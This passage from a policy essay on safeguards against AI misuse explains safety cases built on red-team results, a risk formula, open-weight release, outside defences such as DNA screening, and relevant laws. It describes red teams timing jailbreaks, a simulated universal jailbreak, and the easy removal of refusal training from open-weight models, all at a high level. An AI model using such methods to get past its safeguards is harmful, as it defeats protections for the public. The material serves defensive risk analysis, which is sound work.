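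GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists five current practices: filtering data before pretraining, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. All five concern the developer's own model or service. A company that makes synthetic DNA has different evidence, such as the sequence ordered and the buyer's name, so its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the developer's. This is a good reason to have safeguards outside AI companies even when the companies' own safeguards work well.

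### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

A miss rate doesn't show how many attackers would give up before finding a way through. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped develop a method for estimating this as part of an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it holds.

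*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, a group of people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer those requests. After each hour of work, the developer records how many requests each member has got the model to answer, with partial credit for answers less useful than those a model without safeguards would give.

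Red team members keep their accounts during the test because banning them would interrupt it. Whenever the system would have banned one of them, the developer adds time to their score. The size of this penalty depends on how long it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

The developer then uses these times in a model of risk:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

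The average chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep working. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time different people would invest, the average is ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. Safeguards make the same progress take longer:

p<sub>guarded</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>unguarded</sub>(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a person would make per week with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

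Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack. With an unguarded model, 100 requests over ten weeks would give each of them a 20 per cent chance of success. The red team's results imply that the safeguards add 15 weeks. The table leaves out the smaller chance of succeeding sooner, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time needed | 10 weeks | 25 weeks |
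| Share of novices who would persist that long | 30% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | 10 × 30% × 20% = 0.6 | 10 × 5% × 20% = 0.1 |
| Expected successes per year with no AI model | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Successes the model adds | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If each attack caused $100 million of damage, the safeguards would reduce the added harm from $55 million to $5 million a year. It would still be possible to get past them, but most attackers would run out of patience first.

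The risk estimate can change after release, since many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. In the example, the developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps the red team working afterwards, and has a month to fix any problem. If it can't fix the safeguards in time, it restricts access.

Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices needed time to carry out their projects. A one-month deadline would be much too slow for harm that takes only a few days or a few requests, and the researchers leave that problem open.

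The method has other weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and some of the most important, such as the number of attempts, are experts' guesses. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, so the developer would need a different argument about well-funded groups. It also assumes that nobody outside the company will remove the safeguards, so it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

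The calculation also excludes harm to legitimate users. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) recommends a broader approach that considers safety alongside issues such as privacy and equity.

The method is probably more useful for noticing changes in risk than for measuring it exactly. If the red team needs half as long after an update, the developer knows the risk has increased, even if nobody can say by how much.

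The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions other ways a developer can make its case, such as arguing that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or preparing society for what it can do (by securing critical infrastructure, for example). In the formula for risk, this preparation reduces the damage per success or the chance of success.

### What survives when the weights are released

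A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, many of its safeguards stop applying.

| Safeguard | After someone downloads the model |
| --- | --- |
| Input filters and output checks | Gone, unless the new operator adds its own |
| Logs, bans, fees and verified access | Gone |
| Refusal training | Still in the copy, but fairly easy to remove |
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Still in the copy, and more expensive to reverse |
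| Email filters, software updates, screening of DNA orders | Unaffected |

Rescorla writes that people can remove refusals from current open-weight models with minimal loss of ability, and that uncensored versions of popular models are widely available. Better protection for future models won't change these copies. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that protection from filtering the training data lasts longer than refusals do.

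Attackers who switch to an open-weight model have to provide their own computing power and use a model somewhat weaker than the best hosted ones. This may be a serious obstacle for an amateur, but Rescorla thinks it won't stop well-funded attackers, even those who know little about AI.

Downloading an open-weight model also removes all the provider's layers of defence at once. If a fifth of attackers could run an open-weight model good enough for their purpose, perfect filters on every hosted model would still leave that fifth unaffected.

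Some people run open-weight models on rented computers, so the hosting company is another place to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This wouldn't affect people who run models on their own hardware.

### Defences outside AI companies

Defences outside the AI system work the same way whether the attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. How well they work varies widely between fields.

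Email is one of the easier cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences against phishing are scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, and companies have been improving both for about two decades.

Voice fraud is harder to stop. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 because a fake version of her daughter claimed to be in legal trouble. Phone companies can confirm that a call comes from the number displayed, and phones could warn people more clearly about unconfirmed calls. Rescorla doesn't expect a complete solution, since fraudsters were already deceiving people this way before AI.

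In cybersecurity, the main defence is to fix flaws before attackers use them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders more time to do this (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Rescorla reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. But Mozilla had early access. If an organisation doesn't, attackers with similar tools may discover the flaws in its software before it can distribute a fix.

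Rescorla recommends starting with critical systems, such as hospitals and power supplies, and with widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. Developers could also use AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent certain kinds of flaw. Such rewrites used to be too expensive for most projects. However, engineers can't easily review that much new code, so it isn't yet clear how much the rewrites would improve security.

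Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat more hopeful about defence. For years, automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and anyone could download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. The two also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly defended.

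In biology, an attacker needs physical materials as well as information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. Rescorla agrees that defences will largely have to be in the physical world, because nobody can stop attackers from using open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends society-wide measures to complement technical safeguards. However, Rescorla warns that AI might help someone design a variant that is harder for screening to detect.

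Outside defences are weakest against sexual images. The usual tools for finding images of child abuse compare each upload with a database of known images, so they can't recognise a newly generated one. Closing a website may not help much either. The site Mr. Deepfakes shut down after press coverage and a new US law, but research cited by Rescorla suggests its users moved elsewhere. Rescorla still thinks strict rules on mainstream platforms and AI services could greatly reduce the number of such images by making them harder to produce and share.

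Defences outside AI companies also place a great burden on the rest of society, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. For example, everyone now has to be more careful about trusting realistic photographs. It would be unfair to leave that work to banks, hospitals and ordinary people when a developer could prevent the same harm with little effort.

### Five questions for placing a safeguard

The answers to five questions go a long way towards showing where a safeguard belongs.

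1. Is one success catastrophic or irreversible? If so, safeguards have to act before the answer or action takes effect, and bans are only a backup.
2. Is the harm visible in the text or image? If so, a trained model or a classifier can recognise it. If not, someone has to check the user's identity and purpose, or protect the target.
3. Does the misuse need many requests? If so, the provider has time to notice a pattern and close the account. If not, the safeguard must work the first time.
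4. Who controls the weights? If the attacker does, only filtered training data and defences outside the AI system are likely to hold up.
5. What does a false positive cost? If it costs little, the provider can block broadly. If it costs a lot, a fallback or verified access is better than a refusal.

Each question corresponds to part of the earlier formula for expected harm or to the downside of blocking people by mistake. Together, the questions suggest that providers should block visible, severe harm before it happens, even if they sometimes block harmless requests. When the text doesn't reveal the harm, providers should vet the user if a single successful misuse would be very serious, and otherwise rely mainly on monitoring and on protecting the target. Protecting the target becomes essential if a good enough open-weight model exists.

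| | Pathogen design | Sexual images of children | Fraud messages | Finding software vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is one success catastrophic or irreversible? | Possibly catastrophic | Irreversible for the child | Rarely catastrophic, but the money may be gone | Sometimes, if the target is critical |
| Is the harm visible? | In detailed guidance, but not in ordinary biology questions | Yes | Usually not | The flaw is visible, but the user's purpose isn't |
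| Does it need many requests? | Usually | No | For mass fraud, but not for one targeted message | Often |
| Who controls the weights? | Providers for the best models; anyone for weaker ones | Often the user | Often the user | Providers for the best models; anyone for some very capable ones |
| What does a false positive cost? | A lot for a few researchers, little for most people | Very little | A lot in total, because so many people write similar messages | A lot for defenders |
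| Main place for safeguards | Training data, strict checks before delivery, verified access, screening of DNA orders | The model and checks before delivery, then platforms and the police | Email services, banks and phone companies, with monitoring and bans | Verified access for the newest models, monitoring, and rapid repair of software |

Sexual images of children are the clearest case for putting safeguards in the model and the checks around it. The harm is visible, a single request can cause it, and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask for such images. Reports to the police are still valuable because they may lead investigators to people who are abusing children.

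A filter strict enough to stop fraud messages would also block a great deal of ordinary writing, and an attacker could easily use an open-weight model instead. Monitoring can still catch an account that produces thousands of similar messages.

Misuse of AI for pathogen design is only partly visible in a user's conversations with the model. A classifier can block detailed guidance, but an attacker might learn a lot from questions that students also ask. Several layers of safeguards are therefore justified, and at least one should check physical materials. Verified access reduces the harm that these restrictions cause to vaccine researchers.

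Allowing only verified users to use a model to find vulnerabilities is worth the burden on defenders only while the leading hosted models are better at this task than open-weight models. Providers should therefore review such restrictions whenever a strong open-weight model appears.

The rule helps less when a harm is catastrophic, undetectable in the text and possible with an open-weight model. Then the only remaining options are outside defences and the developer's decision not to publish the weights.

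### Who can act

Only the developer can choose what goes into the training data and whether to publish the weights. Defences against harm that is visible in the output also naturally start with the developer.

A company that builds a product on a developer's model often knows more about the product's users than the developer does. A bank, for example, can confirm who its customers are and restrict its chatbot to questions about banking. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to these companies as well as to the developer.

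A cloud provider may be the only company able to notice someone misusing an open-weight model on rented computers, though it may have promised not to look at customers' data. Platforms such as email services and social networks can see how content spreads and who receives it. Governments can investigate people, pay for repairs to neglected software and require DNA companies to screen orders.

Each of the many organisations involved may rely too much on the others. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack.

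One way to divide the work is to give responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this idea, called the least-cost avoider principle, in their discussion of liability. For phishing, that is probably the email service; for sexual images of children, it is probably the company running the image generator. But the principle doesn't determine who should pay. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from the beneficial uses, though they know of no legal tool to enforce this.

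Organisations can also warn each other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* welcomes Anthropic's practice of sharing what it learns from misuse with the authorities and other companies when appropriate. A provider that discovers a suspicious biology project could alert a DNA supplier before the user places an order, though this helps only with projects the provider detects.

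### Where the law intervenes

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for advanced general-purpose models on the developer. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties continue after release and also apply to open-weight models that meet the definition. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

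US state laws also focus on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

None of these laws specifies whether a developer should filter training data, requests or answers. They mainly require developers to have a process for managing risk and to disclose some of the results. This lets developers adopt better safeguards as they become available, but it also makes the laws depend on someone checking whether the process works. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that constraints on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. A safety case would give auditors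 a list of claims to check.

The California law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Pathogen design clearly qualifies, but most fraud and sexual images don't. Other laws deal with those, often at a later point. For example, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, by which time other people may already have copied them.

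EU and state AI laws also do little about defences outside AI companies. They don't require email services to scan messages, hospitals to install software updates or DNA suppliers to screen orders. Those defences depend on other laws, public money and the organisations' interest in protecting themselves.
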